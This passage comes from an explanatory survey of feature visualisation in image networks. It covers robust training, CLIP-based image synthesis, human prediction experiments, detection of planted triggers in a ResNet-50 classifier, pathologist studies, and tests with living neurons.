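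Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $x$ is a photograph with label $y$, and $\delta$ is a change to the photograph with norm at most $\varepsilon$. For each photograph, the training program first follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels to search for a $\delta$ that raises the loss. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered photograph. Engstrom and colleagues used seven gradient steps per photograph and $\varepsilon = 3$, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image, a change of norm 3 moves each value by about 0.008, or about 2 of the usual 256 brightness levels.

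The earlier two-feature example shows why this discourages reliance on fine detail. The ordinary classifier has a weight of 0.02 for the coarse feature and 10 for the fine one. For a weighted sum, the most harmful change of norm $\varepsilon$ points against the weights and lowers the logit by $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, about 1 per cent of a typical image's norm, the logit drops by 1.0. The average class A image has a logit of 0.52, so the attack reduces the classifier's accuracy from 69.5 to 32 per cent.

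Each unit of weight on the fine feature adds 0.05 to the average class A logit but lets an attack lower the logit by up to 0.1. Robust training therefore removes almost all of that weight. The table gives the best weights for three values of $\varepsilon$ and the resulting synthetic images, with the norm fixed at 10.05 as before. Each pair lists the coarse feature first.

| $\varepsilon$ in training | Weights | Accuracy on unaltered images | Synthetic image |
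|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.02, 10 | 69.5% | 0.02, 10.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.018, 0.011 | 54.1% | 8.7, 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.010, 0.001 | 54.0% | 10.0, 1.0 |

The synthetic images now consist mainly of the coarse feature, even though the search constrains only the norm. They are still unrealistic because their fine feature is about 50 and 10 standard deviations above the class average. Robust training removes most of the reward for fine detail, but it doesn't guarantee that the strongest response occurs near real images.

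In this example, robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs. The robust ResNet-50 of Engstrom and colleagues labels 57.9 per cent of ImageNet test photographs correctly, compared with 76.1 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. Under attack, the robust network labels 35.2 per cent correctly and the ordinary one 0.1 per cent.

### Images from robust classifiers

Engstrom and colleagues maximised single units in the layer just before the logits, taking 200 gradient steps from noise or arbitrary photographs. In the robust network, maximising a given unit produced the same recognisable feature from different starting images. This feature also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most.

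The same search on an ordinary ResNet-50 and an ordinary VGG16 gave images that looked meaningless, and many still resembled the starting image. Adding random shifts and rotations improved the VGG16 images, but they remained much harder to interpret than those from the robust network.

They also searched for an image that caused the same activations in this layer as a chosen photograph. With the ordinary network, they could match the activations almost exactly with an image that looked nothing like the photograph. But with the robust network, the result resembled the photograph, even if the search started from noise and the photograph showed something outside the training classes. Similar activations in the robust network are therefore much better evidence that two images look alike.

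A companion paper, *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019), generated class images by minimising the loss for the chosen label over 60 steps, which is equivalent to maximising the logarithm of the label's probability. Many of the results look like photographs of the class, but the search started from an image based on real photographs. For each class, the researchers reduced the photographs to 56 by 56 pixels, fitted a multivariate normal distribution to them, and drew the starting image from that distribution.

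Such a starting image is the average photograph of the class plus a random mixture of the ways individual photographs differ from that average. It can supply the typical colours and rough layout of the class. The search had to stay within a distance of 40 from this image, which allows a typical pixel value to change by only about a tenth of its range. By a strict definition, the starting image is a natural-image prior, and it contains far more information about the class than the overall average used in 2013.

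Santurkar and colleagues also started from photographs of other classes and allowed much larger changes. The results came to resemble the target class, so the starting image can't explain everything. This test and the searches from noise are better evidence that the robust network itself supplies recognisable features.

### How close the images come to photographs

Santurkar and colleagues compared their class images with those from BigGAN, a generator trained to produce realistic pictures. They used the Inception Score, which is high when another classifier labels each image confidently and the labels cover many classes. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN's and 331.9 for real photographs. BigGAN did better on FID, for which lower values are better, scoring 7.4 to the robust classifier's 36.0.

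The researchers explain the high Inception Score by noting that their images are essentially adversarial examples. Such images often mislead other networks too, so they can get confident labels without looking realistic. The FID is probably the better guide here. The Inception Score was also less favourable on CIFAR-10, at 7.5 against BigGAN's 9.22.

Neither measure shows how much robust training contributed, because the comparison includes no ordinary classifier. In *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training*, Boychev (2023) trained ordinary and robust versions of the same architecture under the same conditions and maximised their logits with the same search.

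| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | FID of class images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.2% | 152.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 85.0% | 88.25 |
| 150 ImageNet classes | Ordinary | 70.1% | 237.53 |
| 150 ImageNet classes | Robust | 55.8% | 81.2 |

Both networks received the kind of starting images that Santurkar and colleagues used, so the starting images cannot account for the difference. But Boychev fitted them to test photographs and also used test photographs for the FID, which probably makes both networks' scores look better than they should. An FID for the starting images alone would show how much of the similarity existed before the search. Real photographs score 5.39 and 7.62 on the two datasets, so even the robust networks' images are far from matching them.

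### Why robust training might have this effect

The resemblance does not depend on training with attacks. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, used randomised smoothing instead, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its answers over many noisy copies of the image. Their ResNet-50 had learned from photographs with added noise. To make an image for class $t$, they maximised its average logit

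$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[a_t(x + \eta)\big]$$

where $\eta$ is random noise, and estimated the average from 20 copies at each step. The images took on recognisable features of the class, whereas gradient ascent on an ordinary network merely made the starting photograph grainy. With strong noise, the search tended to draw a single object. With weak noise it scattered features across the picture. Even the better images often lacked overall coherence, such as one that showed several overlapping solar dishes.

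Averaging over noise has the same form as transformation robustness. It does not affect a weighted sum, because the noise cancels out, but training on noisy images does change the weights. In the two-feature example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 reduces the best weight for the fine feature from 10 to 0.38 and leaves the weight for the coarse feature almost unchanged. Kaur and colleagues changed both the training and the search, so their comparison with an ordinary network does not show how much each contributed.

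The link also works in the other direction. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) found that training classifiers to have gradients that agree with human perception made them considerably more robust.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) attributes the effect to the direction of the gradients. Natural images occupy a small part of the space of all images, and the paper argues that a robust classifier's gradients point along this part rather than out of it. It also finds that these gradients look similar to the score of a diffusion model, which is the gradient of $\log p(x)$. A search without a natural-image prior leaves out this term. If this explanation is right, robust training builds some information about likely images into the classifier, and an unconstrained search can use it.

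*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), which still uses a robust classifier to guide image generation, offers a related reason. It cites Srinivas and Fleuret, who showed that one can alter an ordinary classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. It then argues that robust classifiers resist this because the attacks during training depend on the gradients. This argument is reasonable for the gradient of the loss, but it does not extend to the gradient of a single logit. In both robust and ordinary training, the softmax cancels any function $k(x)$ common to all the logits, so the robust objective alone cannot explain why searches that maximise a logit succeed.

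### A different network

Engstrom and colleagues describe robustness as a prior that applies during training and affects which features the network learns. They prefer this to constraining the search, because the effects of a search constraint are hard to separate from the network's. Limiting the norm of $\delta$ uses no image data, so robust training in effect moves a generic constraint from the search into the training. Any information about photographs comes from the training set, as in an ordinary classifier, and the method is meant to show what the network has learned from that set.

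This makes the images more trustworthy evidence about the robust network. That network relies much less on fine detail, so an image without it leaves out less of what the network uses.

But the images are little evidence of how an ordinary network trained on the same photographs works. In the two-feature example, the ordinary classifier gets about 96 per cent of its evidence from the fine feature, while the robust classifier's synthetic image consists mainly of the coarse one. Someone who used that image to explain the ordinary classifier would get its behaviour almost exactly wrong. Engstrom and colleagues recommend robust networks as better networks, with features people can understand more easily, and do not propose using their images to explain ordinary ones.

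Following that recommendation means losing about 18 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet. A smaller $\varepsilon$ may offer a compromise. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained with a low limit on the changes, which keeps a high accuracy and still allows image synthesis. However, the method also guides the image with a mask, so its results don't isolate the classifier's contribution.

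### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker avoid this problem by leaving the network unchanged. They use CLIP, which turns both pictures and texts into lists of 512 numbers, called embeddings. CLIP learned to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings, and it has no generator. The search maximises

$$\cos\big(f(I),\, u\big)$$

where $f(I)$ is the embedding of the image and $u$ that of a text such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". The text takes the place of a class label.

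The search adjusts a stack of pictures $P_r$ of different sizes, from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels. The program enlarges them all to full size and adds them up:

$$I = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \tanh\Big( \sum_{r} \text{resize}_{224}(P_r) \Big)$$

The function $\tanh$ keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. A stack that contains every size has about 11.3 million numbers for an image of 150,528 values. The stack can produce any image, because the largest picture could do so on its own.

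Each search takes 100 steps of gradient descent. At each step, the program makes 32 copies of the image, shifts each one randomly by up to 56 pixels, adds noise, and averages the gradients over the copies and three CLIP models. Fort and Whitaker report that one model is enough, but that some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason.

The results include volcanoes, a winter night in Cambridge and national flags. When the target was the embedding of a photograph instead of a text, the search recovered much of the photograph's content and style. Adjusting the pixels directly gave noise-like patterns. Adding shifts, noise and several models introduced some structure, but only the full method gave coherent pictures. Fort and Whitaker conclude that discriminative models contain "rich generative knowledge". They support this mainly with selected pictures and report no FID, Inception Score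 or ratings by independent viewers.

They also corrected the target by adding or subtracting the embeddings of other texts. For many pictures, they subtracted a fraction of the embedding of "Optical Character Recognition", because CLIP otherwise tended to give high scores to images containing written words, and of "multiple exposure", to prevent superimposed images. For the flags, they added "cohesive single subject". These corrections use what CLIP has learned, but the researchers chose them because they knew what a good picture should look like. So a single, complete object in one of these pictures is weak evidence that the uncorrected target would produce one.

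### What splitting the image contributes

Fort and Whitaker call the stack a "multi-resolution prior" and admit that they have no complete theory of why it works. It works partly because it greatly speeds up changes to large areas. If enlarging a picture repeats each value over a block of pixels, each value in the 8 by 8 picture covers 28 by 28 pixels, or 784. If the gradient is 1 for all of these pixels, the gradient for that value is 784, so one step changes the area 784 times as much as the same step in the full-size picture would. If the gradient alternates between 1 and −1, the sum is zero and that value does not change.

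The same reasoning applies to the spectrum of the image. Fort and Whitaker point out that the power of the waves in their images falls roughly with the square of the frequency, as it does in photographs. Now suppose that the gradient is pure static, in which every wave is equally strong. A picture of size $r$ can represent waves with up to about $r/2$ cycles across the image, and it multiplies them by $(224/r)^2$. A wave with $n$ cycles therefore grows in proportion to

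$$\sum_{r=2n}^{224} \left(\frac{224}{r}\right)^2 \approx \frac{224^2}{2n}$$

if $n$ is small. Its strength is roughly proportional to $1/n$ and its power to $1/n^2$. The first step from a uniform grey image would thus produce approximately the spectrum of photographs even if the network had learned nothing. The real gradient is not pure static and the spectrum can change in later steps, but a natural spectrum is poor evidence of what CLIP knows. The stack favours slow waves about as strongly as the 2017 recipe does with its frequency scaling and Adam.

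But a stack of resized pictures contains no volcanoes and is the same for every text, so the differences between a picture of a volcano and one of Cambridge must come from CLIP, apart from random variation. The flags are perhaps the most convincing examples, because the Swiss flag has straight edges and flat colours, whereas a plume of smoke looks rather like the soft clouds that the stack already favours. The flags are recognisable, though Fort and Whitaker admit that the results are far from perfect.

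The method therefore uses no photographs during the search, but it favours images that share one general property of photographs. Like other generic constraints, this preference may hide fine detail that matters to the network. The results also may not carry over to the output units of an ImageNet classifier, because CLIP learned from captions, which give far more information than one label per picture.

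### A follow-up with independent recognition

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, applied the method to Gemma 3 4B, a language model that also accepts images. They took the activations for a word such as "Jupiter" in one layer and searched for an image that caused similar activations there. The search started from uniform grey and used no photographs, but at first it gave more weight to the middle of the picture to encourage a single central object.

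The researchers then asked a different model, GPT-5, to name what each image showed. For the first layer of Gemma, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and activities, about 70 per cent of the seasons and 30 per cent of the celebrations. These results are stronger evidence than a selection of pictures, because GPT-5 played no part in the search.

However, these figures come from questions that named the category, and a guess among four seasons is right a quarter of the time. Without such hints, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals. Wybitul and colleagues also say that people cannot reliably recognise the images, and that the constraints may sometimes be so strict that the search misses a real match between word and image. A failed search therefore does not show that the model lacks the connection.

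## Do the images predict what a unit does? Tests with people, planted triggers and living neurons

Someone may recognise what a synthetic image shows and still misjudge what the unit responds to, so researchers have to test the image against a separate measurement. They can show people the synthetic images and ask them to predict how the unit responds to photographs. They can also plant a known association in a classifier and check whether people discover it, or make images for living neurons and record how strongly those neurons respond.

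### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran what they believed to be the first prediction test on hidden units. For each question, participants saw two photographs, one of those that most activate a given Inception-V1 channel and one of those that least activate it, and had to pick the one with the higher activation. As clues, they got reference images, usually nine that activate the channel strongly and nine that activate it weakly. These were either synthetic images, made with the settings of the 2017 recipe, or other photographs. A control condition had no reference images.

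In the first experiment, 10 people who knew about convolutional networks answered questions on 45 channels. In the second, 10 experts and 13 lay people answered questions on 80 channels, with varying numbers of reference images. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Reference images | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: nine strong, nine weak | 82 | 92 |
| Second experiment: nine strong, nine weak | 72 | 91 |
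| Second experiment: one strong | 64 | 73 |

Without reference images, participants were close to the 50 per cent that guessing would give. To allow for guessing, suppose that participants know the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guess among $n$ options on the rest. Their accuracy is then $a = k + (1-k)/n$, which gives

$$k = \frac{a - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}$$

In the first experiment, $k$ was 64 per cent with synthetic images and 84 per cent with photographs. In the second, with the same number of reference images, it was 44 per cent with synthetic images and 82 per cent with photographs. Synthetic images clearly helped, but photographs helped much more. Participants in the first experiment were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

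Experts did no better than lay people. Nine of the 45 channels in the first experiment were chosen because they seemed especially easy to interpret, but participants did only slightly better on them than on the randomly chosen ones. The difference was not statistically significant, so an unlucky choice of channels does not explain the weaker result for synthetic images. However, accuracy fell from 82 to 72 per cent between the experiments, which suggests that it depends a good deal on the choice of channels and participants.

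One could object that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test questions also use photographs. For example, a participant who sees the clock photographs for the curve unit 3b:379 may think it detects clocks, and would still choose correctly if the answer is another clock. A participant who has seen only synthetic curves understands the unit better but has a harder task, because they have to judge which of two cluttered photographs contains more curves.

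Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly needed for natural inputs. That is a good reason to prefer photographs for predicting responses to similar photographs. But the test does not distinguish features that cause a response from features that usually appear alongside them, and isolating causes is one of the main reasons for making synthetic images.

### Covering part of a photograph

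A year later, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people could predict the effect of an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels covering part of it. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who knows what the unit responds to should choose the copy that still shows it.

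The questions covered 18 units of Inception-V1. Five groups of 50 crowd workers each saw a different set of reference images:

| Reference images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Nine synthetic images | 67 |
| Nine photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs with everything but the most important patch blurred | 66–67 |

People did slightly better with synthetic images than with no references, but not significantly better than with photographs. Even that first gain looks modest compared with the results of two simple rules that use no information about the unit. Always keeping the main object visible scores 63 per cent, and so does always covering the area with less variation. If synthetic images isolate causes in a way that people can use, they should have helped more than photographs in this test.

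But the test may be too crude to detect such a benefit. The blurred photographs showed participants where an important patch was, yet they helped no more than ordinary photographs. Two of the researchers who designed the task took it themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers. The square covers about 16 per cent of a 224 by 224 image. If a unit responds to the curved rim of a clock, a square that large will often cover the numerals and hands as well, so participants will make the same choice whether they think the unit detects clocks or curves. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed size and shape of the square limit the test's precision. They also found that people tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation.

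The result is therefore good evidence that people gained little from these images in this task, but weaker evidence that the images contain no causal information, since they may contain information that people were unable to use.

### More networks and less extreme photographs

Both studies used Inception-V1, the network for which researchers had developed the 2017 recipe. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the choice between two photographs to nine networks, including larger convolutional networks, vision transformers, and networks trained on 400 million captioned pictures. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units. About 76,000 answers passed all the quality checks, enough for 30 different people to judge each unit.

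With photographs as references, people scored about 80 per cent for every network. Synthetic images were less helpful for every network tested with them. The researchers did not use them for the vision transformers because they saw no generally accepted way to make such images for that design. The larger and newer networks were no easier to understand than Inception-V1 with either kind of reference, and with synthetic images people tended to score lower on networks that were better classifiers.

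This decline may be partly due to how the images were made. The researchers adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network but kept most other settings, which earlier researchers had tuned mainly on Inception-V1. In the 2025 study of VITAL, ResNet50 also recognised its own Fourier class images poorly, which is another reason to suspect the settings. People's low scores on newer networks could come from hard-to-understand units, unsuitable images, or both.

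The exception was a robust ResNet-50, whose synthetic images helped people significantly more than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, and more than those of any other network except Inception-V1. People's predictions, and not just the look of the images, therefore support the claim that robust training makes synthetic images easier to use. Photographs still helped far more, even for the robust network.

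Zimmermann and colleagues then asked harder questions about units in an ordinary ResNet-50 and in one trained on captioned pictures. They used photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of those with the most extreme activations, and kept the reference images the same. In a collection of 1.3 million photographs, about 13,000 activate a unit more strongly than one at the 99th percentile. Accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply.

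So the earlier scores apply only to the very top of a unit's range. The theorems of Geirhos and colleagues concern the worst case, whereas this experiment shows a practical difficulty with randomly chosen units. Strongly activating photographs do not solve this difficulty either.

### A test from 2026 with a language model as judge

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, put the same kind of question to a language model instead of human participants. They wanted to explain the features that sparse autoencoders find in image networks. For each of 1,000 features, they chose five pairs of photographs. The photographs in each pair were similar overall, as measured by the network's activations, but differed strongly in how much they activated the feature. GPT-5.6-Terra had to predict which photograph in each pair activated the feature more.

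Gu and colleagues started from a real photograph instead of using activation maximisation. They strengthened or weakened one feature in the network's description of the photograph, and a trained decoder turned the altered description back into a picture. The table gives GPT-5.6-Terra's accuracy for features of the network DINOv3, on photographs of bird species and on ImageNet.

| Evidence about the feature | Birds (%) | ImageNet (%) |
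|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 74.1 |
| Strongly activating photographs | 66.3 | 74.7 |
| Strongly activating photographs and altered pictures | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| Strongly and weakly activating photographs | 73.0 | 76.9 |
| All the photographs and the altered pictures | 74.8 | 76.2 |

Weakly activating photographs improved accuracy much more than the altered pictures did, especially for birds. The altered pictures helped a little with birds, where features can differ subtly, for example in the presence or density of a pattern, but slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet. Some of Borowski's participants had also said that the weakly activating references mattered to their decisions.

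These figures are not directly comparable with the human scores, since the judge and the questions differed. They suggest that a synthetic picture can add useful information to what photographs provide when it shows a single change to an otherwise familiar scene. But because a trained decoder draws the picture, it is again hard to know how much of the change comes from the network under study.

### Triggers planted in advance

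In all these tests, nobody knows for certain what a unit detects, so researchers can only check predictions of its activation. In 2023, Casper and colleagues planted twelve triggers in a ResNet-50 classifier, so they knew the correct explanations in advance. Four triggers were stickers, such as the smiley emoji. Four were visual styles. For example, a photograph redrawn in the texture of elephant skin made the classifier answer "ice cream". The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made it answer "cicada".

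Casper and colleagues compared nine methods for making or finding images that reveal a trigger. Each method produced 100 images per trigger, and the researchers kept the ten that best met that method's objective. They showed these to 100 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options, so chance accuracy was 12.5 per cent. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together.

The methods differ in how much they draw on photographs:

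| Method | How it makes the image | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier coordinates, output unit or hidden units | Adjusts waves, starting without a photograph | Among the worst |
| TABOR | Adjusts pixels in part of a real photograph | Among the worst |
| Adversarial patch | Adjusts a patch pasted into real photographs | In between |
| Pattern network, hidden units | Adjusts a small network that turns coordinates into colours | In between |
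| Pattern network, output unit | The same | Among the best |
| Robust feature-level adversaries, two versions | Adjust a trained image generator or its internal activations | Among the best |
| SNAFUE | Selects real image patches that resemble synthetic ones | Among the best |

Three of the four best methods use a trained generator or real image patches. The fourth, the pattern network, uses neither and starts with no knowledge of photographs. Nguyen and colleagues used the same kind of network for their unrecognisable images in 2014. Its success shows that a search can reveal planted triggers without a learned generator. Its regular shapes and flat colours may suit emojis and stars, or they may be easier to recognise than the scattered fragments that Fourier coordinates tend to produce.

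Casper and colleagues found no compelling evidence that images made with Fourier coordinates helped. This result matters more for the 2017 recipe, because they made those images with Lucent. Images for hidden units were also less useful than images for the output unit, even though they had chosen the ten hidden units that most increased the target logit. They suggest that a trigger usually affects a combination of units, and that images for single hidden units add distracting features that have little to do with the trigger.

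The comparison puts methods that begin without a photograph at a disadvantage. Four of the triggers work only in pictures of a particular class. For example, a green star makes the network classify a wallet as an orangutan, but does not do this for other objects. Most of the other methods could add their patches to photographs of wallets. A method that starts from noise and maximises the "orangutan" logit would have to produce both the wallet and the star, or something equivalent, while ordinary orangutan features also raise the logit.

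Even with the best methods, people found the right trigger no more than half the time on average. No method worked in general for the style triggers, although they changed the classifier's label in 82 to 100 per cent of cases. Some methods did reveal the ordinary-object triggers, which changed the label in only 31 to 43 per cent of cases. A trigger's strength is therefore a poor guide to how easily people can find it in a synthetic image.

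Casper and colleagues also tested 16 techniques for highlighting the important parts of an image on pictures that contained the trigger. Most struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector did. This supports searching for new images. However, Casper and colleagues point out that networks tend to learn planted triggers as unusually strong associations, which probably makes the task easier than it would be in practice.

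### The competition of 2024

The benchmark led to a public competition, which Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. Entrants tried to beat the best earlier result, an average of 49 per cent correct. With eight options, the guessing formula gives a $k$ of about 42 per cent for that result, so people would still have been guessing on more than half of the questions. As before, 100 people judged the images from each method. A new version of the generator-based method set the record.

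In a second challenge, the entrants themselves had to name four secret triggers, all ordinary objects: a spoon for "lawn mower", a carrot for "drum", a chair for "coho salmon" and a potted plant for "punching bag".

| Entry | Main source of evidence | Correct, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Patches from a trained image generator | 4 |
| TextCAVs | Ranked list of words, without synthetic images | 4 |
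| Prototype Generation | Images made by adjusting pixels, without a generator | 3 |
| FEUD | Synthetic patch, refined with a description and a diffusion model | 3 |
| SNAFUE | Real image patches | 1 |

Tagade and Rumbelow's Prototype Generation, which uses only generic constraints during its search, did as well as one method with a trained image generator and better than one that relied on real patches. The only wrong answer was a Christmas tree instead of a potted plant, which is a similar object. Entrants were not given a list of eight options, so three correct answers are unlikely to be luck. But the rules allowed entrants to find the triggers by any means, and one person's reading of the images does not show how well others would do. There were also too few triggers to rank the methods reliably.

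Tagade and Rumbelow had to change their method for the competition. They added a term that rewards variety and replaced the plain logit with an objective based on cosine similarity, which depends more on the direction of an activation vector than on its magnitude. Maximising the logit had tended to obscure triggers with the stronger features that the network had learned for the class.

Suppose, to simplify, that filling one area of the picture with frog skin raises the "bullfrog" logit by 3, while putting the trigger emoji there raises it by 2. If the areas contribute independently, the best image contains only frog skin. It shows something the unit responds to but leaves out the trigger. The trigger's absence from the image is therefore no evidence that the network is free of it, even if the search has found the true maximum.

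The changes reduced this problem but did not remove it. Tagade and Rumbelow think that finding triggers reliably would require more images at once and careful tuning of the variety term, which could make the method hard to use at scale. However, Casper and colleagues suggest that the method's weak constraints may suit it to uncommon features, an advantage that the competition did not measure.

### Pathologists and tissue types

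For a classifier trained on medical images, the relevant question may be whether a specialist can recognise what it has learned. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, studied UNI, a vision transformer that other researchers had trained on microscope images of tissue. They kept UNI's weights fixed and trained a final layer on top of it, once to classify nine types of tissue found in and around bowel cancer and once to classify eleven types of cancer. To make each class image, they started from random values in Fourier coordinates and maximised that class's logit for 8,192 steps, without a learned generator.

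Four pathologists independently labelled the class images and real scans, and could also mark an image as uncertain. Gustav and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P$ is how often two pathologists give an image the same label, and $P_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. For the nine tissue types, kappa was 0.75 for real scans and 0.31 for class images. If the pathologists used all nine labels equally often, they would agree by chance on a ninth of the images. These kappas would then correspond to agreement on about 78 per cent of the scans and 39 per cent of the class images.

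All four pathologists could agree on a label and still be wrong, so Gustav and colleagues also compared the labels with the class they had made each image to represent. The pathologists were fairly accurate overall. They could often recognise fat by its large empty-looking spaces, lymphocytes by their dense clusters of small dark nuclei, and tumour tissue by its crowded, irregular glands. They had more trouble telling muscle from the connective tissue around a tumour, both of which contain long, thin cells and stain pink.

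These results are encouraging for class images made without natural-image priors, but they may partly depend on the subject being tissue. Pathologists recognise many tissues by a repeated texture, so repeated fragments can look right in an image of tissue, even though repeated heads look wrong in an image of an ostrich.

The class images for the eleven cancers were much harder to identify. Adenocarcinomas of the bowel, lung and prostate all showed similar glands, and pathologists sometimes mistook breast cancer for kidney cancer. They also agreed less about real scans of these cancers than about scans of tissue types, so some of the confusion reflects how similar the cancers look under a microscope, as Gustav and colleagues argue. The similarity cannot explain all of the confusion, because the pathologists agreed even less about the class images than about the real scans.

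The study also included pictures that contain more information from real scans. To make them, the researchers grouped similar scans, averaged their activations in a middle layer, and searched for an image whose activations matched the average. Kappa for the tissue types was 0.58 with these pictures, between the values for class images and scans. This is consistent with information from real tissue making a picture easier to recognise, but these pictures also differ from class images in other ways, including the layer they target.

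Gustav and colleagues describe the images as exploratory summaries, not as explanations of what causes the model's decisions. A pathologist who recognises fat in a class image confirms that the image resembles fat, but not that the classifier identifies fat by the same signs. One could test this by removing the empty-looking spaces from a real scan and checking whether the fat logit falls.

### Living neurons

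Activation maximisation was inspired by the problem of finding which stimuli excite living neurons. An experimenter cannot calculate a gradient for a living neuron, because nobody knows all the connections between it and the eye. Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, discuss two ways round this. Walker and colleagues, among others, fitted an artificial network to recordings from neurons and then ran ordinary activation maximisation on that network. Xiao and Kreiman's own method, XDream, searches without a gradient.

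In an inception loop, which Walker and colleagues used in the mouse visual cortex, experimenters then show the synthesised images to the neurons they recorded from. In a later example, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, researchers showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice and recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex. They trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response, used the networks to synthesise images, and showed these to the same neurons.

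The last step is essential because the search can find images that score highly only because the model is wrong. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times per second for a photograph and 5 times for a patch of static. The model, which was never trained on static, predicts 20 for the photograph and 30 for the static. A search using the model will favour the static, and only a new recording from the neuron will reveal the error. Artificial classifiers don't allow this check, because the search runs on the same network that is being studied.

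A strong response to a synthetic image still needs to be compared with responses to suitable control images. If the synthetic image has more contrast than the controls, for example, the neuron might be responding to the contrast rather than the pattern. Even a fair comparison shows only that the whole image is an effective stimulus. The experimenter would have to change parts of the image to find out which ones matter.

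XDream presents images to the neuron directly, keeps those that cause the strongest responses, and combines and alters them to make the next set. The images come from a generator of the same family as the one Nguyen and colleagues used in 2016. Xiao and Kreiman report that in macaques, XDream's images drove neurons more strongly than a large set of photographs did. Because the generator learned from photographs, this result does not show that a search without a natural-image prior would work as well.

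To study XDream in more detail, Xiao and Kreiman applied it to artificial networks without using their weights. For one output unit of CaffeNet, the best of more than 1.4 million ImageNet photographs caused an activation of 40.6. After showing the network 10,000 images, XDream found one with an activation of 72.4. It beat the best photograph for the vast majority of the units they tested. The images need not look realistic. One made for the "loudspeaker" unit had features that resembled a loudspeaker's but did not show a convincing loudspeaker.

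With plain pixels in place of the generator, the search did poorly in most layers, although it worked as well as the others in an early one. Adjusting more than 150,000 separate values is very hard with only 10,000 trials and no gradient, so this result does not show that activation maximisation needs a generator. Fitting a model to the neuron restores the gradient and makes a search over pixels practical, but the results then depend on the model's accuracy.

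Such a model can also produce images for weaker responses. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images*, a study of neurons in the primary visual cortex of monkeys, started from white noise and adjusted the pixels until the model predicted a target firing rate, for several neurons and several rates. Showing a series of these images to a neuron would test the model's predictions for less extreme responses, where synthetic images gave people almost no help in predicting how artificial units would respond.
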